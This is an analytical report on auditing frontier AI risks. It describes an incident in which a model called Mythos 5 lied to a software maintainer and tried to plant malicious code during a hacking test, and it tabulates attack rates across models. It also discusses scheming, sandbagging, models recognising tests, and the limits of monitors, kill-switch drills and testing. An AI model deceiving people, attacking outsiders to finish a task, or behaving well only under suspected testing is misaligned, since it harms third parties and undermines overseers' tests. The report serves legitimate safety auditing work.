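Scheming involves a hidden aim, but as far as anyone can tell, Mythos 5 was pursuing the aim AISI had given it, which was to get the flag. AISI describes the deception as a by-product of that pursuit. Järviniemi and colleagues also think the model was probably trying to complete the task, though they note that its motive is difficult to analyse.

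The case is strong evidence that a frontier model, under permissive conditions, may deceive and attack strangers to finish a job, and that accurate information about the victims may not stop it. It is not evidence of a hidden long-term aim, because a model with such an aim would have had good reason to behave well during a government test. The case also doesn't show how often models behave this way in ordinary use, since customers get models with the classifiers switched on.

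But it was a small-scale loss of control, because the agents acted against outsiders for up to three days before anyone stopped them. One agent also posted public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. If the maintainer had accepted the code, the lack of a hidden aim would not have made the project's users any safer.

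Earlier assessments of these models had not pointed to anything like this. In June, Anthropic had rated the alignment risk from Mythos 5 as "very low", and in September its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". An attempt to corrupt one software project is far from a catastrophe, so it does not contradict either rating. An auditor would still want to know whether the assessment behind the June rating could have predicted the conduct in July. The same question applies to AISI's own testing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) had reported no confirmed sabotage of safety research in four models, but a clean result on one kind of misconduct is weak evidence about other kinds.

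### Eight models in 100 scenarios

The replays begin in the middle of an attack, so they measure whether a model continues one. UK AISI had used a similar design in its sabotage tests, which give a model a record of sabotage already under way. Starting an attack is a bigger step, so Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking challenges in which the model had a clearly stated target and its previous attempts had all failed. They counted how often it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

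| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning for not going through with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
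| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have a rate of zero in the table, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work. An auditor who looked only at the rates would miss this difference. It matters because a more capable successor to GPT-5.5, or an easier victim, might produce a much higher rate. The rate did rise with capability from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because it ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

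Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. In only 2 percent of runs, Mythos 5 considered in its written reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. The later models did so much more often. The 3/n rule would put the attack rate of Opus 5.5 below 1 percent, but this bound applies only to situations that the model takes for the same kind of test.

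In 89 percent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated, which was true in this simulation. Its rate of 32 percent may therefore overstate what it would do to real people, while Opus 5.5's rate of zero may understate what it would do. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when a model's output describes its surroundings as simulated, because Mythos 5's output described a real person the same way.

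### Training against covert behaviour

Researchers had tested models for scheming well before the incident. In December 2024, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research published *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. They gave models a goal and put them in situations where scheming would help achieve it, for example by letting them discover that their developers had different plans. Five models schemed in at least one test, and OpenAI's o1 kept up its deception when answering more than 85 percent of follow-up questions. But in most of the tests the researchers had told the model to pursue its goal strongly, so the results showed that models could scheme when pushed but did not establish that they were inclined to.

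The next year, Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to train the behaviour out of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes how they taught the models to reason about written rules against covert action before acting. Covert actions included secretly breaking a rule and deliberately doing badly in a test. The researchers then measured how often the models took such actions across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks.

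| Model | Covert actions before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

These are roughly thirtyfold reductions, and at least some of the improvement is probably real. But the models' reasoning often showed that they recognised the alignment tests as tests. The study found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common, and the researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the reduction.

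In an extreme case, test recognition could explain the whole fall in o3's measured rate. Suppose a model acts covertly in 13 percent of situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises none of the tests, its measured rate is 13 percent. If training teaches it to recognise 97 percent of them and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 0.13 × 0.03, or about 0.4 percent. Those rates would match o3's before and after training, but the model would be no safer in use. Recognition probably explains only part of the fall, but the two rates alone can't show how much. Such training might also teach a model to hide its scheming better.

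### What the 2026 system cards report

Anthropic now looks for test awareness with tools that examine a model's internal activity as well as its words. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic found signs of unstated reasoning about whether the model was being tested in about 29 percent of Mythos Preview transcripts.

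For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a stricter measure, which counts a transcript only if evaluation awareness appears to have shaped something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the share as 43 percent, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema criticises the card for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair, and an auditor would make it too, because the 43 percent is harmless if the model acts the same way whether or not it suspects a test, but the whole assessment is in doubt if it behaves well only when it suspects one.

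OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (Mowshowitz, 2026), reports more signs that the model knows when it is being evaluated. OpenAI also found that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. If the newer model recognises more of the tests and behaves better when it does, it could behave worse than the older model elsewhere despite the similar scores.

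Models also make the opposite mistake and take real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.1 Sol, which reports reasoning about being in a simulation in 0.76 percent of the company's real internal traffic. At that rate, a company whose agents do a million jobs a day would have thousands of cases a day in which an agent might treat real systems and people as if they were simulated.

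### A control objective for scheming

A control objective for scheming should describe conduct, because nobody can observe a model's aims. "The model does not scheme" would be useless for that reason. One possible wording is that a model breaks a written limit and conceals this in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks where breaking the limit would help it, and that the rate is no higher in real use than in testing.

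| Part of the objective | What an auditor could check | Where the check runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Written limits | Sample the agents' instructions and confirm that each one states which systems and people are off limits | Whether the model obeys them |
| No concealment | Compare the model's account of its work with an independent log of its actions | Work that looks sound but is subtly wrong |
| A rate under test | Rerun a sample of the tests and grade them again | Whether the model recognised them |
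| The same rate in use | Look for broken limits in logs of real work | Concealment that succeeded |

The first row would have caught a real failure in July, and applying it requires no knowledge of AI. The second works well for a model that overreaches to finish a task. Mythos 5 lied to a maintainer, but its actions were in AISI's transcripts, so the researchers could reconstruct them afterwards. A scheming model, however, would also have reason to make its logged actions look innocent.

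Testing becomes difficult in the third row and may be impossible in the fourth. UK AISI calls testing what a model will do when it has the opportunity (alignment) a significantly harder scientific problem than testing what it can do (capability). An approver can't tell which old payments an auditor will pick, but a model under test can examine the whole scenario for signs that someone invented it. A company could make its tests harder to recognise by building them from real, logged tasks. But risky situations seldom occur in real work, so someone has to add them, and the additions may reveal that it is a test.

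The comparison with real use also depends on someone noticing the bad cases. If a search of a million logged tasks finds no concealment, the model may be honest, or it may conceal things well. The company can't tell which from more logs alone. It also needs another way to learn what happened.

Much of the evidence also comes from the model itself. Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on its written reasoning and its answers to questions, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify either. In the replays, Mythos 5 could answer a question about the attack correctly and then continue the attack, which is a good reason to treat a model's answers as weak evidence, like answers from staff. The written reasoning was more useful, and AISI could not have understood the incident without it. But a monitor that reads the reasoning may be less reliable if the model has reasoned its way to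 treating a harmful action as acceptable.

A company can rely less on all this by limiting what an agent can reach. AISI concluded that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". AISI is adding tighter network controls, monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. An auditor can test containment without making assumptions about the model's aims. The auditor can run a script inside the test environment that tries to contact an address outside the permitted list, then check whether the connection fails and how soon anyone notices.

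Containment works better for tests than for useful work, because an agent that maintains a company's software needs access to that software. A scheming model could do damage using permissions it properly holds. The Institute for Security and Technology therefore argues that tests before deployment should no longer be the main control. It would give more weight to releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, handling incidents and regularly renewing their authorisation. An auditor could check each of these measures from records. Together they would limit the damage from a model that passed its tests dishonestly, but they would not reveal whether a model had done so.

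### Evidence from inside the model

If a model's words and actions can mislead, its internal activity might be better evidence. Interpretability is the study of what the numbers inside a model represent while it works. Failure-First, a project that studies how AI systems fail, reports that Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine Mythos Preview. While the model was breaking rules, Anthropic regularly found internal signs of rule violation, concealment and strategic manipulation, even where the model's written reasoning didn't clearly indicate them.

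For an auditor, this would be like a bank statement that the accounts department played no part in producing. Anthropic also argues in its risk reports that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and independent evidence of this kind could strengthen or refute that argument.

Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December 2026, announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from trying to fully explain neural networks and towards safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. The team was having more success translating internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production. But the team said these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

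Reliability matters because real cases are presumably rare. Suppose a monitor catches nine in ten cases of deliberate concealment and wrongly flags one honest transcript in 1,000. If ten of a million transcripts in a day contain concealment, it would catch nine and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Reviewers would have to read about 110 flagged transcripts to find each real case, and in many of them the model's explanation might sound reasonable.

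An auditor could test such a tool on models whose hidden aims someone already knows. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using interpretability, analysis of the training data and tests of behaviour. An auditor could turn this into a regular check by having an outside party prepare ten models, toss a coin for each to decide whether to plant an aim, and keep the answers sealed. Random guessing would get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts. Even a tool that scored well might miss an aim that developed in training without anyone intending it, because such aims may be harder to find than planted ones.

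## Writing new controls: the Cloud Security Alliance's Catastrophic Risk Annex

If each developer writes its own control objectives for risks such as scheming, nobody can compare one company's clean audit with another's. The SL5 draft offers common wording for only one of the five risks, the theft of weights. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit best known for its work on cloud computing security, is planning a broader set of controls, the Catastrophic Risk Annex. It would extend an existing catalogue of AI controls to the most serious risks, and independent assessors would test the new controls. No other project tries so directly to add these risks to a general catalogue.

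### The AI Controls Matrix

The annex builds on the alliance's AI Controls Matrix, first published in 2025. Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 domains (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). Most of the domains, such as encryption, logging and data-centre security, come from the alliance's older catalogue for cloud computing. Model Security, with 13 controls, is specific to AI. The matrix divides responsibility among five roles, including the model provider, so it has instructions for developers, whereas COSO mainly advises their customers.

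For Level 1, a company answers the matrix's 320 questions about itself and publishes the result in the alliance's STAR registry. Level 2 combines an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with automated scoring by the alliance, according to Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026). Anthropic and Microsoft have submitted entries, and Microsoft reached Level 2 within weeks of the programme's launch.

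The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) gives the wording of the controls, several of which would help with frontier risks. For example, a developer has to log all inputs to and outputs from its models. If the logs covered its own engineers' use, an auditor would have most of the evidence needed to examine internal deployment. The developer also has to check a model's cryptographic signature whenever it loads the model from storage, and under the guidelines it should treat model theft as a category of security incident.

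Other controls come close to covering these risks. The one on continuous monitoring covers unexpected changes that "could degrade model performance", so it would not cover a model that suddenly became better at designing viruses. Most of COSO's metrics have the same gap. The control on risk management lets the company accept risks, and the guidelines' examples of risks are data bias, drift and unintended outcomes. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* lists the titles of the 243 controls in an earlier version. The titles include security boundaries for agents, sandboxing and human supervision, but none mentions capability thresholds, internal deployment or scheming.

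Bregkou compares the matrix with other frameworks and finds that all but five of its 247 controls have at least a partial counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001. The matrix therefore mostly adds detail on subjects that the ISO standard already touches on. The comparison counts only the matrix's controls that another framework lacks, so it would not reveal a subject that the matrix leaves out.

### Too abstract, too static, too narrow

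The Cloud Security Alliance announced the project on 29 April in *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026). It argues that traditional frameworks don't consider systems that act autonomously, use tools and operate at scale. It says controls written for older systems are often too abstract to check, too static to show what a system does while it runs, or too narrow to deal with failures that spread across systems.

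The announcement doesn't name any such controls, but the alliance's matrix has some. One requires policies and technical measures that "ensure the security of the Training Pipeline", which is no easier to check than "payments are appropriate". Another requires a developer to compare hashes of its model files at least once a year and whenever a model changes hands. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the file, but Mythos 5 attacked a software project in July without any change to its weights. A third control covers threats "specific to each AI model". The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of OpenAI's agents working together, which an analysis of one model at a time could easily miss.

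The annex would identify the matrix's most relevant controls, add new ones where there are gaps, and specify the evidence and tests an independent assessor needs. The alliance gives four examples of what assessors might do: verify that an agent can't bypass human approval, test whether limits on its actions stop it from gaining more power, demonstrate that kill switches and rollback work under pressure, and check that monitoring detects unexpected behaviour. All four are closer to re-performing a control than to reading a policy about it.

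### The timetable

The CSAI Foundation, a non-profit the alliance launched for AI security and safety, runs the project with funding from Coefficient Giving. A group of experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and national security writes the controls. The project page, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Catastrophic Risk Annex*, shows that the timetable has become looser since April.

| Stage | Plan in April 2026 | Project page in July 2026 |
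|---|---|---|
| Control language | June to September 2026 | 2026 to 2027 |
| Test protocols | October to December 2026 | No separate stage |
| Pilot audits | January to June 2027 | 2027 |
| Completion | July to December 2027, with public registry entries | December 2027 |

In a press release of 5 August, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) described the controls as still to be developed. Under the April plan, the control language was to be finished by September, but by early December the Alliance did not appear to have published any official control text.

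A delay of a few months is not very surprising, since the SL5 Task Force took a year to publish its first draft. The project's total length may matter more, because a developer with one major release every 110 days would release about five models between the project's start in June 2026 and its completion in December 2027.

Other bodies may set expectations sooner. In October, the AI Security Institute announced in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) work with developers on the practices and controls it considers most urgent. These could later inform formal standards, but the institute does not intend to make them compulsory.

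### A hard stop within sixty seconds

A March 2026 draft on the alliance's research site shows how such controls might read. It predates the expert group and is not the group's text. One proposal is a hard stop within sixty seconds.

The 60-second limit is precise, but an auditor would also need to know when the clock starts, what counts as stopped and which systems the order covers. A fuller objective might require every agent in a listed system to have taken its last action within 60 seconds of an order from any of five named people. This would include any agents and scheduled jobs that other agents started.

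Someone would also have to justify the number. If 1,000 agents each act once every five seconds, they take 12,000 actions a minute. That might be acceptable for agents that write documentation, but not for agents that can change a company's production servers.

A drill would test the fuller objective well. The auditor first sets up some difficult cases, such as an agent that has started a second agent, a job due to run ten minutes after the order, and a process on a rented server. Then, without warning, perhaps at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, the auditor asks one of the five people to give the order while the agents do harmless work. Finally, the auditor checks network records that the agents can't alter to see when the last action took place.

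Twelve monthly drills without a failure would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 22 percent. Lowering that bound to 5 percent would take 59 drills without a failure. Few companies would halt important work that often, though they could run most of the drills on a copy of the system. The auditor can also learn more from the stopping times than from the number of passes. Twelve stops of 50 to 59 seconds would all pass, but with much less margin than twelve stops of 8 to 15 seconds.

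Successful drills don't show how quickly staff would notice a real emergency, because each drill starts with the order to stop. In AISI's July test, staff took up to three days to notice the problem and at most an hour to end the runs, so a sixty-second stop would have made little difference. The person in charge may also hesitate if stopping would make customers lose a day's work, a pressure that is absent when an auditor asks for the stop.

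The drill also covers only the listed system. A stop might not reach a rogue deployment of the kind METR considered plausible, because nobody would have listed it. A stop also does not recover stolen passwords or remove malicious code that an agent has already put elsewhere.

Finally, agents in an ordinary drill have no particular reason to resist. A tougher drill would give one agent the task of surviving the stop and let specialists help it. If the agent failed, the company would know that the methods it tried don't work. That is useful, but the company would still know little about whether a more capable model could succeed with other methods.

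### The five risks and the announced controls

The Cloud Security Alliance has named three families of controls: autonomy limits, tool governance (rules on which tools an agent may use and how) and containment. It also plans tests of how well systems resist jailbreaks. The table compares these plans with the five risks.

| Risk | Closest announced control or test | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
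| Dangerous-capability thresholds | Resistance to jailbreaks | A measure of what the model can do, and a level that triggers stronger safeguards |
| Theft of weights by a state | Containment, if the thief is the model itself or acts through it | A named class of attacker, and protection against spies, insiders and break-ins |
| Internal deployment | Autonomy limits and tool governance, if they cover the developer's own agents | A register of internal models, and an assessment before staff use them |
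| Sudden capability gains | Monitoring for unexpected behaviour | Forecasts, safety margins and new tests after a change |
| Loss of control and scheming | All three families, human approval and kill switches | A way to detect concealment, or good conduct that depends on recognising a test |

The plans fit loss of control best, because most of them concern agents in operation. An agent that goes beyond its task, as Mythos 5 did, would face limits on its tools and network access whatever its aims. For dangerous capabilities, the annex would supply only one of the two indicators that Stelling and colleagues recommend, because a jailbreak test measures the safeguards but not the capability.

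Internal deployment could fall outside the annex. Virtualization Review's *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push* (2026) reports that the annex will focus on controls that assessors can test in production environments. But the AI Security Institute warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A developer could pass every test on its public service while running an unreleased model with fewer restrictions in its research department.

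The alliance introduced its three families with the words "such as", so the expert group may add others. The group's national security members would be well placed to write controls against theft by states, and they could start from the SL5 draft. The table shows gaps in what the alliance has announced, which the finished annex could fill.

### Adapting a standard instead

Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley had already tried another approach, adapting existing standards for developers of large models. Their *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* follows the structure of NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and explains what the framework's general items mean for these developers. It also draws on ISO/IEC 23894.

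One item in NIST's framework, for instance, calls on an organisation to determine and document its risk tolerance but, like COBIT's risk appetite, leaves the level to the organisation. The profile tells the developer to set thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks. It quotes NIST's advice to stop development and deployment safely where catastrophic risks are present, until the organisation can manage them. The developer should check this and the other high-priority steps before each major stage of development or deployment, so the first check comes well before public release.

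The profile covers more of the five risks than the annex's announced families do. It tells developers to use red teams to look for dangerous capabilities, and it also covers loss of control, protection of model weights, and models helping with biological weapons. The 2025 version added material on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test of hazardous abilities. The profile addresses internal deployment less specifically, mainly through the decisions made before each stage.

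Barrett and colleagues could cover so much because they tell developers to track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet, whereas the annex is supposed to concentrate on what assessors can test in real environments. This breadth makes their profile less precise. The developer chooses its own thresholds and applies many of the measures "as appropriate", so an auditor could confirm that a threshold exists but would have no standard for judging it. The annex's expert group could take its list of risks from the profile and state which of them have no adequate test.

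Both approaches rest on unsettled science. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review from Oxford, finds no stable scientific consensus. It also notes that existing risk standards date from when AI systems were narrow, and that frontier safety practices often fit them badly. An adapted standard may therefore keep outdated assumptions, while a new control may set a number, such as sixty seconds, before anyone knows whether it is right.

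### What a certificate would prove

A company that passed an audit against the finished annex could appear in a public registry under the heading of catastrophic risk. Customers, insurers and politicians might read the entry as evidence that the company's models cannot cause a catastrophe, even if the assessors had tested only agents' permissions and kill switches. Risks with no workable test would be the easiest to overlook, because the annex would contain no controls for them that a company could fail.

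A company can comply with formal requirements and still fall well short of safety. METR (2025) published a template for a safety framework, based mainly on the EU's code of practice and to a lesser extent on other sources, including California's SB 53. Companies can copy its wording freely, but METR says it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

A certificate is less reassuring the more often unsafe companies get one, even if nearly all safe companies pass. Suppose 100 safe and 100 unsafe companies apply, and 95 of the safe ones pass. If 80 of the unsafe ones also pass, only 54 percent of certified companies are safe, barely more than the 50 percent among all applicants. If only ten unsafe companies pass, the share rises to about 90 percent.

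The Cloud Security Alliance plans to test the controls in pilot audits with real organisations before finishing them, which it says will ensure that they are "both meaningful and implementable". Pilots should quickly expose a control that assessors interpret differently, or one that a company can satisfy with paperwork alone. They may be worse at showing how often unsafe companies would pass, because the companies that volunteer are likely to be careful.

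Planted faults would help with this. A pilot company could secretly connect an agent to a server that the kill switch doesn't reach, let another agent skip an approval step, and remove one research cluster from the logs. If the company planted 20 such faults and the assessors found them all, they would probably miss fewer than 14 percent of similar faults. If they found only eight, the alliance would have good reason to change the tests before certifying anyone.

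## Can these controls be tested at all?

A company that plants 20 faults for its assessors knows the right answer to each one, so it can mark their work. Nobody has the right answers for what a frontier model will do in situations it has not yet met. This is the starting point of an argument that some controls on such models are inherently untestable. The argument combines three claims:

- Some failures are so rare that no feasible number of tests would reveal them.
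- No general procedure can determine how an arbitrary program will behave.
- A model may behave differently when someone is testing it.

All three are true, but a system's ability to recognize tests is the most serious problem because it can make a whole class of tests worthless. Rare failures limit how strong a claim tests can support. The lack of a general procedure has little bearing on any particular system.

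### Failures too rare to sample

Aircraft engineers faced the problem of rare failures when computers took over flight controls. Catastrophic failures had to occur less than once in a billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to test such software. Its example system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, so it fails about once in 10 billion hours.

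| Copies under test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure is also too few to estimate a rate with much confidence, so a proper test would take even longer.

Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves the program less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the bugs in one experimental program and estimated that finding the 23rd, the last one that mattered, would take about 340,000 years.

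Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after a system has run for t₀ hours without failing. On their assumptions, the probability that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A thousand clean hours therefore give only an even chance of a thousand more, and an observer who wants even odds of a billion clean hours must first see a billion.

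Any further confidence has to come from other evidence, such as the developer's record. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, the same kind of reasoning gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will succeed next time. For a developer whose first nine models were safe, the probability that the tenth is safe would be 10/11, or about 91 percent. Even this estimate assumes the tenth model resembles the other nine, which is doubtful after a jump in capability.

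AI developers do have one advantage over aircraft engineers, which is that they can run many tests quickly. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely but that testers can run quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to about 16 months. A developer can also run thousands of copies of a model at once. But in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier paper and noted that cheap computing now let engineers simulate very long tests, so it mattered more whether they could trust the test environment and the software that judged the results. The same doubt applies to AI tests in which one model grades another.

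Cheap computing also increases how much a model is used. Suppose a model will do N tasks before its successor replaces it, and the company wants 95 percent confidence that the chance of even one catastrophic failure during those tasks is below 1 percent. The failure rate per task must then be below 0.01/N. By the 3/n rule, the company needs 300N tests without a failure, or 300 tests for every real task. A model that does a million tasks a day for 110 days would need 33 billion tests.

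Sampling can still support more modest claims. To show that a model conceals rule violations in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks, a company needs about 3,000 tests in which it finds none. Littlewood and Strigini meant that the limit on what anyone can verify depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing someone will pay for, and they objected to people who cited them for a fixed numerical limit.

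Butler and Finelli saw two options and liked neither: accept a failure rate high enough to measure, or stop trying to establish the rate by experiment. An AI company can make the higher rate more acceptable by limiting the damage from each failure. One failure in 1,000 tasks may be tolerable if someone can undo the worst thing the agent can do, but not if the agent can delete the backups.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

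Rice's theorem (1953) states that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has that property. "Never takes a harmful action" is such a property, so nobody can build a perfect safety checker for all programs.

Suppose the checker existed. For any program P, one could write a new program that runs P in isolation and then, if P finishes, takes a harmful action. The new program would be harmful only if P finishes, so the checker's verdict on it would reveal whether P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for all programs, so the checker cannot exist.

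An auditor needs a verdict only on the program the company runs, not on every possible program. Some programs are easy to check. For example, a program that adds two numbers, prints the result and stops is harmless, and the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving it.

A checker may also answer "don't know". If it approves only programs that it can prove safe, and the company runs only those, no unsafe program runs, but the checker also rejects some safe ones. Many programming languages include checkers like this for narrower properties, and programmers learn to write code that passes. Johnson and Butler likewise argue in *Design for Validation* that mathematical verification of aircraft computers is practical only if engineers design the system to suit it.

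The theorem also concerns programs that may run forever with unlimited memory. A model that reads and writes a limited amount of text has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could try them all. But a model that recognises 100,000 different word fragments has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 fragments. That is too many to test, so the auditor still has to sample.

Containment avoids much of the problem because the auditor only has to examine something like a firewall, which is far simpler than the model behind it.

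Stating what to prove about a frontier model is a harder problem. "Sends no data to an address outside this list" is precise enough, but nobody has a comparable definition of "does not deceive its users". Littlewood and Strigini also warned that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, not to the system in the real world, so it does not cover a cable that the description leaves out. They found that by 2011 the tools for such proofs had improved, but nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

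### Tests that the model recognises

Reliability testing assumes that the system behaves in tests as it does in use. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, and a short calculation shows how much this weakens the evidence.

Suppose a model recognises a share d of tests and always behaves well in those. In the rest, it fails with probability p, the same rate as in real use. A randomly chosen test then reveals a failure with probability p(1 − d), and n tests are all clean with probability

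(1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

Setting this equal to 0.05, as for the payments sample, makes p(1 − d) about 3/n. The upper limit on the real failure rate, with 95 percent confidence, is therefore

p ≈ 3 / (n(1 − d))

In effect, the only tests that count are the n(1 − d) that the model fails to recognise. The table shows the result for 3,000 clean tests and how many tests the company would need to restore the 0.1 percent limit.

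| Share recognised (d) | Tests that count | Upper limit on the real failure rate | Tests needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,500 | 0.2% | 6,000 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 1% | 30,000 |
| 0.99 | 30 | 10% | 300,000 |
| 1 | 0 | None | No number is enough |

Moderate recognition does little harm. If a model recognizes half the tests, the limit only doubles, and the company can compensate by running twice as many tests. Recognition becomes a serious problem as d approaches 1.

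The formula depends on several assumptions, and most of them are doubtful:

- The unrecognised tests are as likely to provoke a failure as real tasks are. If the most tempting scenarios also look the most artificial, the model will recognise those and miss the dull ones, and the true limit will be higher.
- The tests are independent. Three thousand versions of one scenario may provide little more evidence than a few different ones.
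- The graders notice every failure. If they miss half, the limit doubles.
- Recognition makes the model behave well. Mythos 5 did the opposite when it treated a real maintainer as part of an exercise.
- The model never takes real work for a test. If it sometimes does, and behaves well as a result, its real failure rate is lower than the formula suggests.

The auditor also has to know d. The model's written reasoning and internal activity can reveal some cases of recognition, but they give only a minimum for d, and the formula needs a maximum. When d is high, a small error in it changes the limit substantially. The limit is 5 percent if d is 0.98 and 10 percent if d is 0.99.

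One way to estimate a maximum is to test whether a model can tell evaluations from real use, ideally after training it to do this well, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) recommends. If a trained copy could do little better than guess, d would probably be low. If it could tell them apart nearly every time, the auditor should assume that the original might too.

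When d is 1, the auditor needs a different kind of evidence. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution mainly during them. Repeating the official test would never have exposed this, but American researchers found the excess by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. The equivalent for a model is to examine its real work. This is harder than measuring exhaust gas, which software can't disguise, because a model might make harmful work look sound.

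### Surprise checks and fraud

Auditors could reply that they have always tested people who know about the audit and want to look honest. They count the cash in a till without warning, ask the bank for a balance instead of relying on the accounts department, and question employees separately. These methods can work even if a dishonest cashier knows that audits happen.

The comparison with financial auditing works best for records of past work. An auditor can sample transcripts of a model's real work just as they would sample past payments, and because the work wasn't staged, there was nothing artificial for the model to notice. The auditor can then check the transcripts against network records that the model can't alter, as they would check payments against a bank statement.

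The comparison is much weaker for staged tests. A surprise cash count works because the cashier can't tell the day of the count from any other day, and so has to keep the till in order all the time. In a staged test, the scenario itself can reveal to the model that it is being tested, even if the test is unannounced.

Fraud investigators also have advantages with no clear equivalent when investigating a model. Stolen money usually ends up somewhere, colleagues may report a thief, and the threat of prison deters some people from stealing. But an auditor can restart a model, unlike a person, from the same point thousands of times and change one detail at a time, as the AI Security Institute did with the July attack.

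Financial audits can also miss fraud, especially if several people collude and forge documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of AI companies, the less demanding of which can find honest mistakes but are less likely to find intentional deception by the company. AI audits also have to consider deception by the model, which could mislead even an honest company.

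### Arguments in place of samples

A safety case can support a claim without billions of tests because it gives reasons why a failure is unlikely, and a critic can examine each reason. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) makes such an argument about Claude Opus 4's sabotage risk, meaning the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's policy did not yet require such a report, and the company produced it as practice.

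The report, which Anthropic (2025) finalised in October of that year, makes three general claims:

- Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next.

After each claim, Anthropic asks whether deception by the model could have distorted the evidence. It then examines nine pathways to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of later models or sabotaging decisions within a major government. For each pathway, it considers how much reassurance comes from the model's limited abilities and apparent goals, the company's chances of detecting a problem, and factors specific to that pathway.

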